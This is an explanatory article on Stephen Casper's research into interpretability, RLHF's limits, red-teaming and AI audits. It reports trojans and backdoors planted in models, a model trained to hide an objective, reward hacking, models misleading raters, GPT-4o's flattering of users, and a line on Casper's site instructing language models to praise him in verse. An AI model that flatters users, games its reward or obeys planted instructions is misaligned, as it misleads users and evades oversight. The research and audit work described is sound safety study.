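# Stephen Casper's writing on interpretability, red-teaming, the limits of RLHF and AI governance

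## Casper's career, his website and his critique of interpretability research

Stephen Casper, known as Cas, is a computer scientist who works on the safety and governance of artificial intelligence. He became an assistant professor of public policy at Harvard Kennedy School in 2026, after a PhD at MIT and a research residency at the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI models. He and Anka Reuel lead a Harvard research group, which is described on the Belfer Center's *Technical AI Governance Research* page. He often criticises big technology companies, and his official biography says he has never worked for one or signed a non-disparagement agreement.

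His personal site, stephencasper.com, collects his papers, posts and talks. An unofficial copy from late 2025, when Casper was still a doctoral student under Dylan Hadfield-Menell, lists work from 2020 onwards. The early papers are about the internal structure of neural networks, and the later ones are about human feedback, audits, open-weight models and policy. The page ends with a note telling language models that they love Casper and discuss him only in verse.

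A neural network turns an input into an output using a long list of numbers, called weights, that it learns in training. Its activations are the values it computes from those weights on a given input. Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller dataset. Interpretability is research on explaining what happens inside a network, and mechanistic interpretability is the branch in which researchers try to reverse-engineer the network's computations. Red-teaming means searching for inputs or conditions that make a model behave badly, so that someone can fix the fault.

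### The engineer's test

Casper became known in interpretability research partly by criticizing it. In February 2023, under the forum name scasper, he began a twelve-post series on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers publish. In the first post, *The Engineer’s Interpretability Sequence (EIS) I*, he pointed to a database of 5,199 interpretability papers and wrote that the research "is not very productive and may be on course to stay this way". He admitted that the sentence was bait and promised to add nuance later.

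Casper argued that developers usually judge a model by its score on a test set, but a test set contains only the situations somebody thought to include, and a model can score well for bad reasons. Interpretability tools could, in principle, expose behaviour that the test set misses. He reasoned that if safety researchers want the tools for this purpose, they should judge a tool by whether it helps an engineer diagnose or repair a real model.

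Casper accepted three kinds of proof for an interpretation. A researcher can use it to predict how the model will handle unfamiliar inputs, to guide an edit that changes the model's behaviour as intended, or to replace the network with something simpler that does the same job. His example was a single neuron in an image classifier that seems to respond to dogs. A picture that suggests dogs gives only a hypothesis, and a stronger response to dog photographs is weak evidence. But if removing the neuron stops the classifier from recognising dogs and leaves everything else intact, the interpretation has been of some use. In a comment elsewhere, Casper listed twelve papers that he thought had provided such proof. Nine used interpretability tools to construct inputs that fool a network, two used them to guide edits, and one reverse-engineered part of a network, though he doubted that reverse engineering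 would scale.

The standard does not count depth of understanding by itself. Daniel Filan, who had once supervised Casper as an intern, questioned this in a May 2023 podcast interview, suggesting that a basic science of neural networks would be worth having. Casper agreed, but he wanted more engineering because powerful systems might arrive soon, because safety researchers were already putting most of their effort into basic understanding, and because practical tasks show whether a field is making any progress.

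### The charges

Casper's first complaint was about evidence. Researchers don't know in advance what each part of a network does, so when they propose that a part does a certain job, they have little to check the proposal against. Many, he wrote, simply judged their results by eye. To avoid singling out weak papers, he took every paper with "interpretability" in its title at NeurIPS 2021, the largest AI conference. There were four, and in his view none tested its method in a way that an engineer would find compelling. Four papers chosen by title are a small sample of a field with thousands, but he also criticized one of his own earlier papers.

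Cherry-picking made the problem worse. Feature visualisation, a popular technique, adjusts an image until it activates a chosen neuron as strongly as possible. The published examples tended to be clear, with recognisable cats or car bonnets, but Casper found that random samples from a public gallery were much less clear. He argued that building papers around their best results leads a field to favour methods that do well in the best case, whereas safety work needs methods that hold up in the average or worst case.

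A language example best illustrates his charge about toy problems. In 2022, Wang and colleagues explained how GPT-2 small, an early language model, predicts the final name in a sentence where Mary and John visit a shop and John then gives milk to someone (the answer is Mary). In their account, the model finds the names, discards any that appear twice, and outputs the one that remains. Casper tried a different case, in which Alice reminds Bob that it is Charlie's birthday and that Charlie wants roller skates, so Bob gives roller skates to someone. The three steps would yield Alice, but the model correctly answered Charlie. The account might be right for the sentences it covered, but it did not explain the model's wider ability.

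Casper's more general worry was that if a human can write down the solution to a task in three steps, a researcher already knows what to look for inside the network, and nobody needed a neural network for the task in the first place. Guessing the mechanism is the hard part, and people were doing it by hand. Casper concluded that automating those guesses was the only mechanistic work that safety researchers should prioritise. One reader thought this was too strict, since it would be enough for the human labour to grow far more slowly than the network. That seems the better standard, though it still rules out most of the work Casper was criticising.

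He also accused the safety community of working in isolation. Its researchers wrote about "superposition", in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, while an older literature studied much the same problem as "disentanglement". A commenter on *EIS V*, the post on these blind spots, agreed and added that work by Geiger, Icard and Potts on causal interventions resembled a method that safety researchers had developed separately.

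### Planting faults to see whether tools find them

The sequence relied on an experiment with trojans, which are hidden behaviours deliberately trained into a model and set off by a particular trigger in the input. Whoever plants a trojan knows the right interpretation, which provides the missing standard for checking other interpretations. A trojan also resembles the failure Casper most feared, in which a model behaves well in every test but badly when it encounters some rare cue.

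In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted twelve trojans, four of each type, in ResNet-50, a standard classifier that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. They did this by fine-tuning the network on data in which a small fraction of images had a trigger and a false label. Its accuracy on clean images fell by only 2.9 percentage points.

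| Type of trojan | Trigger | Example | How often it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | A small picture pasted into the image | A smiley emoji makes any image a "bullfrog" | 92–98% |
| Style | The whole image redrawn in some texture | Elephant skin makes any image "ice cream" | 82–100% |
| Natural feature | An object really present in the photograph | A fork makes any image a "cicada" | 31–43% |

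The team first tried sixteen saliency tools, which highlight the parts of an image that a decision supposedly depended on. The test was easier than real debugging, because each tool was given an image that already contained the trigger and only had to highlight it. An engineer looking for an unknown fault would not have that image. Even so, most of the tools struggled to beat a simple edge detector, which uses no information about the network.

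Feature synthesis methods need no such image because they build one from scratch that pushes the network towards a chosen output, in the hope that the trigger will appear in it. The team tested seven existing methods and two new ones of its own. For each method, 100 people looked at its ten best pictures for each trojan and picked the trigger from eight options, so guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. Another 100 people saw the output of all nine methods together, for a total of 1,000 participants. No method helped people identify the trigger more than half the time on average, and none succeeded in general with the style trojans. Combining the methods gave the best overall score, but the margin was not statistically significant.

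Trojans are unusually strong associations, so they are probably easier to find than natural faults, and a real engineer would not have a list of eight possible answers. Both points make the tools' poor scores look worse. But the test covered only twelve trojans and used one survey format, and Casper and colleagues themselves doubted that failing it was strong evidence against a tool. The best single methods also included a technique that Casper had helped invent and new variants his team had built on it, which is a reason to want outsiders to run similar tests.

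The evidence for the argument about mechanistic research is only indirect. Most mechanistic methods cannot generate new inputs, so they could not be tested directly. The closest test compared visualizations of neurons inside the network with visualizations of the output neuron for the target category, and the visualizations of inner neurons helped people less.

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports on four featured entries that outsiders submitted to a contest built on the benchmark. The entries set a new record, but helping people to diagnose trojans reliably remained difficult.

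### Two networks with a hidden rule

Casper set a separate challenge for mechanistic interpretability researchers. He invented two labelling rules, trained a small network on each, published the networks and asked people to work out the rules by examining the networks' internals. Unlike in most earlier work, the researchers could not choose a task they expected to be able to explain.

The first network sorted handwritten digits into two groups. Its hidden rule measured how far each image was from one particular image by adding up the pixel-by-pixel differences. Very near or very far images were labelled 1, and those in between were labelled 0. The second network, a one-layer transformer (a tiny version of the networks behind chatbots), labelled pairs of whole numbers *x* and *y*. Its rule was deliberately convoluted. It added 3 to a score if *x*² was less than 200√*y* and subtracted 2 if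 *y*² was less than 600√*x*. It then added a term based on the remainder when the whole-number part of *x*^1.5 is divided by 8, made one more correction in part of the range, and gave the label 1 unless the final score was negative.

Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved both within months. *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges* describes their work on the digit network. Late in the network, they found some detectors that responded to images resembling the hidden one and others that responded to its opposite. Either kind of match produced the label 1. They checked this explanation with causal scrubbing, which swaps out activations that should not affect the answer if the explanation is right. In *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, Casper called this a clear win for mechanistic interpretability. He regretted one of his hints, a copy of the hidden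 image, because it had let another entrant find the rule by playing with the model, without doing any mechanistic work.

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn showed that the transformer computed its answers almost entirely in its embeddings, the lists of numbers by which it represents each input, and that its attention layers did very little. They did not recover the rule, and they argued that nobody feasibly could, because the network had learned to label points by their neighbours instead of learning the rule. Casper accepted the solution "with an asterisk" and concluded that if networks mostly interpolate between examples, searching them for tidy programs will yield little, and thorough explanations of large models are unlikely.

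One tiny network trained on a rule designed to be awkward is limited evidence for such a broad conclusion. The result can also be read as a success, because the two researchers worked out how the network reached its answers and correctly reported that it contained no neat program. An interpretability method that can establish this has worked, even if the finding disappoints people who hoped for a program.

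### Should the tools be useful yet?

The best objection to the whole sequence came in the comments on the first post. Ryan Greenblatt, then at the AI safety lab Redwood Research, asked why anyone should expect interpretability research to have produced useful tools already. If researchers had a clear plan and were still building its missing parts, a lack of applications would be no cause for alarm. But they might only have a hunch that the research must help eventually. Greenblatt thought such hunches were very common and worried that people could waste a great deal of effort on them.

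Casper found the first possibility plausible but knew of no one who had spelled out such a plan. Neel Nanda, a leading mechanistic interpretability researcher, offered superposition as an example. He said Anthropic's interpretability team was concentrating on it because researchers could not properly understand how language models work until they understood superposition. Lawrence Chan, another safety researcher, agreed that Anthropic was a clear case, since superposition almost entirely blocked the standard approach of matching each concept to a direction in the network's activations.

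Greenblatt also challenged Casper from a more skeptical position. Casper had called it uncontroversial that safety researchers should care about interpretability. Greenblatt replied that, for mechanistic interpretability, one could plausibly argue that nothing besides training and running a model would turn out to matter. They were partly discussing different things, because Casper defined interpretability as almost any way of better predicting or describing a system. The exchange about superposition was more productive because it raised a question that later events could settle.

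### How the critique has aged

Anthropic's main tool against superposition was the sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Ideally, a person can recognise each feature. In May 2024 Casper published ten predictions about the company's next paper on the method, with a probability for each. All the predictions he had rated above 50% came true, and none of the others did. The paper found safety-relevant features in a large model, but it did not show that the method beat existing ways of finding or removing a harmful behaviour.

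He gave the paper 1 − *p* points for each thing on his list that it did and −*p* for each thing it did not, where *p* was the probability he had assigned. The total equals the number of achievements minus the number he had expected, so with a score of −0.74, he had expected about 3.7 and got three. This small shortfall is weak support for the suspicion he went on to voice, that "safety washing" might explain the research better than practical safety work did. Readers objected that a venture capital firm, not Anthropic, had told policymakers that the problem of opaque models was solved. Casper conceded that this was basically fair, though he still thought Anthropic's phrasing had contributed. His technical point was stronger. When a reader cited the paper's experiments in steering a model's behaviour as a practical use, he replied that nobody had compared them with the many other ways of changing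 what a model does.

Later that year he was more hopeful. Schut and colleagues had extracted chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to expert players, which he thought was useful and might not have been possible with other methods. A prediction market at the time put the chance that sparse autoencoders or similar methods would beat simpler techniques on a practical task within a year at 63%, which Casper called surprisingly low. He had also begun to worry that successful interpretability tools could help companies build more capable models.

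By July 2025 Nanda was running Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, and he told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that sparse autoencoders were useful but overhyped. His team had detected harmful requests better with linear probes, which look for a single direction in the activations that corresponds to a concept. Probes reached 99.9% accuracy even on prompts written to get round a model's refusals, and they use little enough compute to run on every query. The autoencoders for one family of Google models had taken 20 petabytes of storage. Nanda thought the field's most ambitious goal, a deep and reliable understanding of what models think, was probably dead, but he still expected partial understanding to be valuable.

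Nanda's examples also show a weakness in Casper's standard. One of the twelve papers on Casper's list of useful work introduced ROME, a method for editing a model's factual knowledge. Its creators made a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and the model then gave directions to Rome when asked how to get to the tower. This passes the engineer's test because an interpretation guided a successful edit. But later work found that if a prompt mentioned the tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the model could answer "Rome". Nanda told Wiblin that the edit had drowned out the old fact without removing it. A practical demonstration can succeed even when the explanation behind it is wrong, so the engineer's test needs follow-up experiments as much as judging by eye did.

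Casper's preferred kind of experiment has fared better than his forecasts. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, using sparse autoencoders, attacks on the model's behaviour and searches of its training data. The experiment applied the trojan benchmark's design to language models, and Nanda commented that such games were among the best tests of technique so far. Because the teams used several methods, the result does not show that the autoencoders were necessary. In a larger exercise since then, AI agents used thirteen sets of tools to examine 56 models with planted behaviours. The agents did best with tools that only query the model from outside. Interpretability tools helped on the easier models but often made results worse on the harder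 ones, and even when a tool turned up the right answer, the agent did not always make good use of it.

By 2025 Casper was writing with researchers whose work he had criticised. He, Nanda and several Anthropic researchers co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a long survey of the field's unsolved problems. Potts (2025) was more optimistic, writing in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that success stories were multiplying fast even as researchers grew used to scepticism and dismissal.

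Interpretability researchers have moved towards simpler tools. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda describes a case in which the first things researchers tried were useless, but subtracting the difference in activations between a single pair of prompts worked. *The Story So Far*, a recent guide to the field's jargon, reports that attempts to use elaborate maps of features, for instance in lie detection, generally failed to beat simpler methods, and that researchers gave up on finding one true technique. It also reports that the field is starting to feel exciting again. Its list of concepts, which begins with linear probes, derives from the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the safety document that Anthropic published with that model. This suggests that a leading developer now uses these methods to examine its own systems.

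## The 2023 survey of RLHF's limits, and red-teaming from scratch

In the same year as his interpretability sequence, Casper examined reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which AI companies used to make chatbots helpful and polite. RLHF trains a model to produce outputs that people are likely to prefer. By mid-2023 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all used it on their main language models, but little public work had brought its flaws together. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) tried to do so. The survey has 32 authors and covers more than 250 papers, according to Casper's (2023) summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute.

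### From comparisons to a trained model

RLHF begins with a language model trained on a lot of text. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. Most people find picking easier than writing a perfect answer, and much easier than writing a rule for what makes an answer good.

Developers use many such comparisons to train a reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single score. To connect scores with choices, they usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model:

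P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r is the score, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give A a 50% chance, and a two-point lead gives it 88%. Only the difference counts, as Lambert (2025) explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, so adding ten to every score changes nothing. Each comparison then contributes this loss:

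−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss is 0.13 if the chosen answer scores two points higher than the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores two points lower. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the average loss.

The last step is reinforcement learning. The language model, now called the policy, writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The aim is to maximise the average of this quantity:

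r(x, y) − β · [log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)]

Here x is a prompt and y is the policy's answer. The policy gives that answer probability π(y|x), and a frozen copy of the starting model gives it probability π_ref(y|x). The average of the bracketed term over the policy's answers is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has drifted from the starting model. The number β sets how heavily drift is penalized. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the 2022 paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, applies the penalty at every token, or fragment of text. Without the penalty, models often learn to write nonsense that scores well.

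### What happens to the other 40%

Suppose that 60% of raters prefer answer A and 40% prefer B. The average loss is lowest when the formula also gives A a 60% chance, which requires a score gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Raters often disagree like this. In studies Casper and colleagues cite, raters agreed with each other or with researchers only 63% to 77% of the time.

Without a penalty for drifting, the best policy always answers A. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review of the theory, states this as a theorem, which would also hold for a 51/49 split. With the penalty, the best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. In this example, the odds of A over B rise by a factor of 1.5^(1/β).

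| Starting model's split between A and B | β | Split after training |
|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 1 | 60/40 |
| 50/50 | 0.5 | 69/31 |
| 50/50 | 0.1 | 98/2 |
| 90/10 | 1 | 93/7 |
| 10/90 | 1 | 14/86 |

The raters' split is preserved only in the first row. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that a real language model never starts out giving all its possible answers equal probability. When they drew pairs of answers from two small models, the starting model usually gave nearly all the probability to one answer in the pair. Even a perfect reward model would not remove this bias.

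A 60/40 policy would not serve the minority well either. It would give every user A 60% of the time, including those who want B, because the reward model doesn't record who preferred what. The score gap also doesn't show why people disagreed. It would be 0.41 whether 60% of raters always chose A and 40% always chose B, or every rater chose A six times out of ten.

Comparisons also don't record how strongly a rater prefers an option. In an example from Casper and colleagues, one option is always worth 1 to a rater, while another is worth 10 in 40% of cases and 0 in the rest. The first wins 60% of the comparisons, although the second is worth four times as much on average. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from richer families and have little interest in the Pell Grant, a form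 of aid for low-income students. Training therefore makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which benefits most users slightly but greatly harms the students who need it.

The survey sums up the problem as "the majority wins", which is right for two answers but not always for more. Siththaranjan and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the survey, proved that if raters compare randomly chosen pairs, the reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, the average chance of beating another answer. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Then A wins 60% of its comparisons, while B wins 40% of its comparisons with A and all of its comparisons with C, an average of 70%. The reward model ranks B first, although most raters prefer A. Raters who understand this can gain by misreporting their preferences.

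### Which problems better RLHF could fix

Casper and colleagues sorted RLHF's problems by stage and by whether better RLHF could solve them. They called a problem fundamental if solving it would require a method that was no longer RLHF. Better practice might still reduce such a problem, but developers would have to avoid RLHF or use other safeguards to cover what remained.

| Stage | Better RLHF could fix | Fundamental |
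|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Unrepresentative raters, biased raters, deliberate sabotage, careless mistakes, missing information, a skewed choice of examples | People judge hard tasks badly, people can be misled, good data costs more, richer feedback takes more effort |
| Reward model | Testing it is difficult and expensive | One person's values are hard to express as a score, one score cannot represent a diverse society, the model may learn the wrong pattern from correct labels, the policy exploits errors in the score |
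| Policy | Unstable training, vulnerability to attack, biases from the starting model, loss of variety | Failure in unfamiliar situations, a tendency to seek power |
| Reward model and policy together | Shifts in the data, a policy that overfits an outdated reward model | None |

Human raters can reward the wrong behavior when they are missing information. In one example, researchers used feedback from people watching flat images of a three-dimensional scene to train a robot hand to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, where it only appeared to be grasping the object. Showing the raters everything relevant would fix this, although presenting it clearly might be hard.

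Problems with the choice of raters are also fixable in principle. OpenAI reported that about half of its raters were Filipino or Bangladeshi and about half were aged 25 to 34. It also chose raters partly because they agreed with its researchers. Other studies found that ChatGPT models became more politically biased after RLHF. Casper and his coauthors suspected the selection of raters but said the exact cause was unclear.

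Sabotage would resemble the trojans in Casper's interpretability work. A malicious rater could approve harmful answers whenever a certain phrase appeared, and so teach the model a hidden behaviour. Screening raters and checking their work would help.

The simplest fundamental problem is that people cannot reliably judge difficult work. In one study, people with unlimited time to check a model's summaries still missed more than half of the critical errors. More careful raters would catch some of these, but the problem should get worse as models surpass the people who grade them.

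Models can also mislead their raters. The reward model learns what people approve of, which may differ from what benefits them. If raters rate confident answers higher, training will encourage confidence even when the answer is wrong. Casper and colleagues thought RLHF needed special caution because people struggle to notice many of the failures it produces.

Reward hacking is when the policy finds answers that score well without being good. It can happen even if no rater was fooled, because a reward model trained on limited comparisons will misjudge some unusual answers, and reinforcement learning searches for high scores, including mistaken ones.

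### Layers, disclosure and objections

Casper and his co-authors wanted developers to combine RLHF with other safeguards, and did not call for an end to it. They suggested safeguards that fail in different ways, such as training against hostile inputs, flagging abnormal ones, testing by outsiders and interpretability. They admitted that many of RLHF's problems are common across machine learning, so another safeguard may fail in the same way.

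They also wanted companies to disclose how they chose and trained raters, how they selected examples, what kind of feedback they collected and how they checked its quality. Companies would also report how the reward model handled disagreement, along with test results, expected risks and plans for monitoring. In the 60/40 case, an outsider could learn that the developer had treated 40% of its raters as noise. Companies could share sensitive details privately with auditors. What auditors need became a large part of Casper's later work. When a reader asked whether openness mattered more for RLHF than for other methods, Casper agreed that its main benefits were not specific to RLHF.

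The distinction between fixable and fundamental problems is weaker than the survey's title suggests. Casper and his coauthors called it soft, and their appendix supports this. They classed vulnerability to attack as fixable, while conceding that nobody had achieved certified protection against realistic attacks. They classed learning the wrong pattern as fundamental because no finite set of examples covers every situation, but that is true of any trained network. They described the difficulty of representing a diverse society as a limit of AI alignment in general. The label "fundamental" therefore doesn't imply that some other method would do better.

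Supporters of RLHF had never promised a complete solution. Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 paper that popularised it, called it a "basic solution" that would help researchers get to harder alignment problems. Casper replied that RLHF's most prominent effects had been on what AI systems could do, though he did not call this good or bad. He had become less sure that the use of RLHF in released chatbots was a sign of a healthy, safety-focused field, because companies' own tests had missed many of the chatbots' failures.

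Lambert, who gave feedback on the survey before publication, makes a more practical case for RLHF. He argues that it carries over to new kinds of request much better than fine-tuning on example answers. It uses judgments of whole responses, and it shows a model what to avoid as well as what to do. He also thinks critics blame RLHF for developers' decisions. In 2023 some chatbots refused to explain how to "kill" a computer process, which he attributes to developers' guidelines for training data and the way they deployed the models. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), a separate review, lists similar problems and expresses hope that better algorithms will follow. Casper and colleagues also expected RLHF to remain important, so the disagreement is over how much to rely on it.

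### Red-teaming without a ready-made detector

A month before the survey, Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) had used human feedback to look for faults. In *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, they criticised automated red-teaming that starts with a ready-made detector of harmful text. A developer who already has a good detector can use it to filter the model's training data or outputs, so red-teaming adds little. Red-teaming is more useful when the team has only a vague idea of what failure looks like.

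The team looked for false statements in the output of a version of GPT-3. It first collected a varied sample of that output and had contractors label 20,000 statements, each twice, as true by common knowledge, false by common knowledge, or neither. The researchers added "neither" after seeing how many statements were vague, obscure, or just opinions. About 60% of the statements were labeled true, 22% false and 18% neither.

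They then trained classifiers on these labels and used reinforcement learning to train another language model to write prompts. They rewarded that model when the classifiers labeled GPT-3's reply as false, and also for varying its prompts. Casper and colleagues described the procedure as a form of RLHF. Without the reward for variety, the model wrote the same prompt in 61 of 100 samples.

The classifiers had judged 30% of the original sample false. With the new prompts, the figure rose to 74%, and many of the replies were about American politics. For comparison, the team repeated the search with classifiers trained on an existing collection of true and false claims. These labelled 95% of the replies false, but the replies showed no clear tendency to be untrue. Many were violent or nonsensical text that made no claim. Labels from ChatGPT failed in a similar way.

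This comparison supports the argument for building a detector around the model under test. The 74% figure is less secure, because it relies on the classifiers' labels. In testing, they identified only 44% of the statements that people called false. Their training data also contained almost no false statements about politics, and some of the political replies were garbled. The authors concluded that the classifiers had generalised to a new subject, but the prompt-writing model may instead have found text on which the classifiers were unreliable, as it had in the comparison. Human labels for a sample of the final replies would have helped to settle this.

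### GPT-4o's flattery

A much larger case of training on approval came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Lambert cites an exchange in which the model congratulated a user who said they felt like both a god and a prophet. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after completing its release.

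OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's explanation. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings sometimes favoured agreeable answers and had probably made the problem worse. This early assessment did not separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

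The episode fits the survey's distinction between what people approve of and what is good for them. It also fits a less prominent warning from Casper and colleagues that developers usually test a reward model by training a policy on it and asking people whether they like the results. Training and testing then depend on the same approval and tend to fail together. At OpenAI, the users who tried the update seemed to like it, and the company's own behaviour tests looked good. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

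The episode also allows a more favourable reading of RLHF. OpenAI's earlier mix of rewards had kept the flattery under better control, so the severity of the problem depended on choices that developers could change. This fits the survey, in which Casper and his co-authors wrote that better methods could reduce even some fundamental problems. OpenAI afterwards promised to test for sycophancy, to let behaviour problems block a launch and to explain even subtle updates. These promises are versions of the survey's two remedies, though Casper later treated the episode as a failure of governance.

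### AI feedback and checkable rewards

Developers have since changed where many of their rewards come from. One approach is to have an AI system judge answers in place of a person. The survey predicted that this would save money, and it should also reduce mistakes caused by tiredness or haste. But the survey objected that somebody still has to make sure the judging system has the right standards. In three experiments it cited, people and AI systems disagreed in up to 10%, 22% and 46% of cases. The highest figure came from the GPT-3 study, where ChatGPT recognised only about a quarter of the statements that people had called false. Today's models are much stronger than that version of ChatGPT, so its error rate is a poor guide to theirs, but AI judges still need to be checked.

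The other change is to use rewards that a program can verify, for example by checking the answer to a mathematics problem. Lambert calls this the newest type of training used after the initial training on text. It eases one of the most serious problems described in the survey, because people don't have to grade the difficult work, and it leaves no rater for the model to flatter. But developers mostly use it alongside training on preferences, which still shapes a model's tone and the kind of advice it gives. The GPT-4o failure arose in the preference training.

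Reward hacking remains a problem after both changes. In the September 2026 edition of his textbook, Lambert still calls over-optimisation "fundamental and unavoidable with RLHF", because the reward model only approximates what people want. He describes the same danger for scoring functions in general, since a policy can satisfy the check without doing what its developers intended. A program that verifies a final answer is harder to fool than a tired rater, but it leaves other qualities unmeasured. The survey's worries about unfamiliar situations and power-seeking also remain, since neither problem depends on where the reward comes from.

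A checkable reward also does not help the 40% who prefer B, because their disagreement has no correct answer. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI conceded in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that one default personality could not suit 500 million weekly users and promised them a choice of several. That would help people who know what they want and can find the setting. Xiao and colleagues tried changing the training penalty to make a model reproduce the reward model's split. This reduced the mismatch by 29% and 41% on two small models. The result supports the survey's view that better RLHF can limit the loss of variety, but the method does not identify which user wants which answer.

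Replacing the reward model may help more. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) compares how far different methods can fall short of the best achievable average satisfaction. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that no other policy would beat in head-to-head comparisons, has the strongest guarantee. RLHF's worst case can be exponentially worse when training limits how far the policy may drift. Nash learning falls outside the survey's definition of RLHF because it does not reduce preferences to a single score.

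## What outside auditors need to see, and how to test safeguards by tampering

OpenAI's own tests missed the sycophancy in its GPT-4o update, and people often cite failures like this to argue that outsiders should test AI models too. But outsiders can find only what their access allows. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that rigorous audits need more than black-box access, which lets auditors send inputs and read outputs. When the paper was written, outside audits of the leading proprietary models had, as far as the public knew, relied on black-box access, and the auditors saw little else apart from summary documents. Casper and his co-authors also wanted every audit to disclose what access the auditors had, because readers cannot interpret the findings without knowing this.

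### Levels of access

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | Finding inputs that make the model fail |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next word | A better-guided search for those inputs |
| De facto white-box | Any computation on the model, run through the developer's systems, with no copy of the weights | Efficient attacks, fine-tuning and study of the activations |
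| White-box | The weights themselves | The same tests with no interface in the way |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documentation, deployment details and internal test results | Tracing a fault to its source and judging the developer's decisions |

White-box attacks are efficient mainly because they use gradients, which measure how a small change in one number would alter the model's output. Without gradients, an auditor has to estimate these effects from many queries.

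Outside-the-box access covers information that nobody could get from a model's weights. If a developer trained a model on feedback from an unrepresentative group of people, an auditor who knows this can look for particular social biases. Researchers with access to widely used training datasets have found hateful content and child abuse material that others had overlooked. Internal test results let auditors avoid repeating work and show how a developer responded to problems it found.

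### What a clean result leaves open

A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can receive 10^100 different twenty-token prompts. Auditors can try only a tiny fraction of them, so they have to guess which ones matter. If they find a prompt that produces dangerous instructions, they know the model can produce them. But they can't rule that out by trying a million prompts without finding one, because the model could still contain a trojan with a trigger that nobody tried.

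A model can also pass a safety test for reasons other than being safe. A developer who knows the test questions can train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying fault. The harmless answers may come from a separate filter, and a black-box tester cannot examine the filter and the model separately. Or the model may have learned to refuse harmful requests but kept the knowledge needed to answer them, so fine-tuning on a few examples can bring the harmful behaviour back.

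Deeper access makes a clean result more informative, though it still doesn't prove that an ability is absent. Casper and colleagues gave the example of checking whether a model panders to users' politics. If no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether a user had said they were liberal or conservative, that would be better evidence against pandering than any number of sample conversations. But a capable model will nearly always represent what a user has just told it, so this test would rarely give a clean result.

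*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box tests are the minimum an informative audit requires. They work on any kind of model, carry less risk than deeper access, and record what the system actually does. This is compatible with Casper's position, since the minimum may not be enough for a high-stakes question. He disagreed more sharply with industry. In 2021 Google told EU lawmakers that there would "always be better methods" of checking an AI system than direct access to its source code, and gave input-output auditing as an example. Casper and his co-authors called the claim unsubstantiated and worried that early black-box audits would become a norm.

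### Leaks, trade secrets and cost

Developers' main objection is that auditors could leak a model or the methods behind it. A leak would help competitors, and it could help criminals if the model were dangerous. Casper and colleagues proposed technical, physical and legal protections.

The technical one is an interface through which auditors run their tests while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Auditors could also develop their tests on a mock model and then submit them to run on the real one. But an auditor could still reconstruct the weights from some combinations of internal values. The paper therefore suggests a process in which developers can contest particular requests and somebody rules on the disputes. According to the paper, nobody had yet designed an interface that was flexible, comprehensive and secure.

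Auditors could get unrestricted access by working at the developer's premises. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear facilities. The legal model is financial auditing, where contracts, professional standards and conflict-of-interest rules govern people who see confidential records. Casper and his co-authors added that a company's own staff may be a greater risk to its secrets than auditors, since AI companies regularly recruit researchers from each other.

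The paper offers less of a solution to the cost of audits. Auditors need expensive computers and scarce expertise, searching for faults may never be profitable, and most existing audits had depended on private money. Help from the developer's engineers would improve audits. Anthropic said after one audit that it could have helped the auditors find more if it had known their plans. But too much help would compromise the auditors' independence, as would letting companies shop around for a lenient auditor. A weak audit can be worse than none if it persuades the public to trust an unsafe system.

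### Using the weights without understanding them

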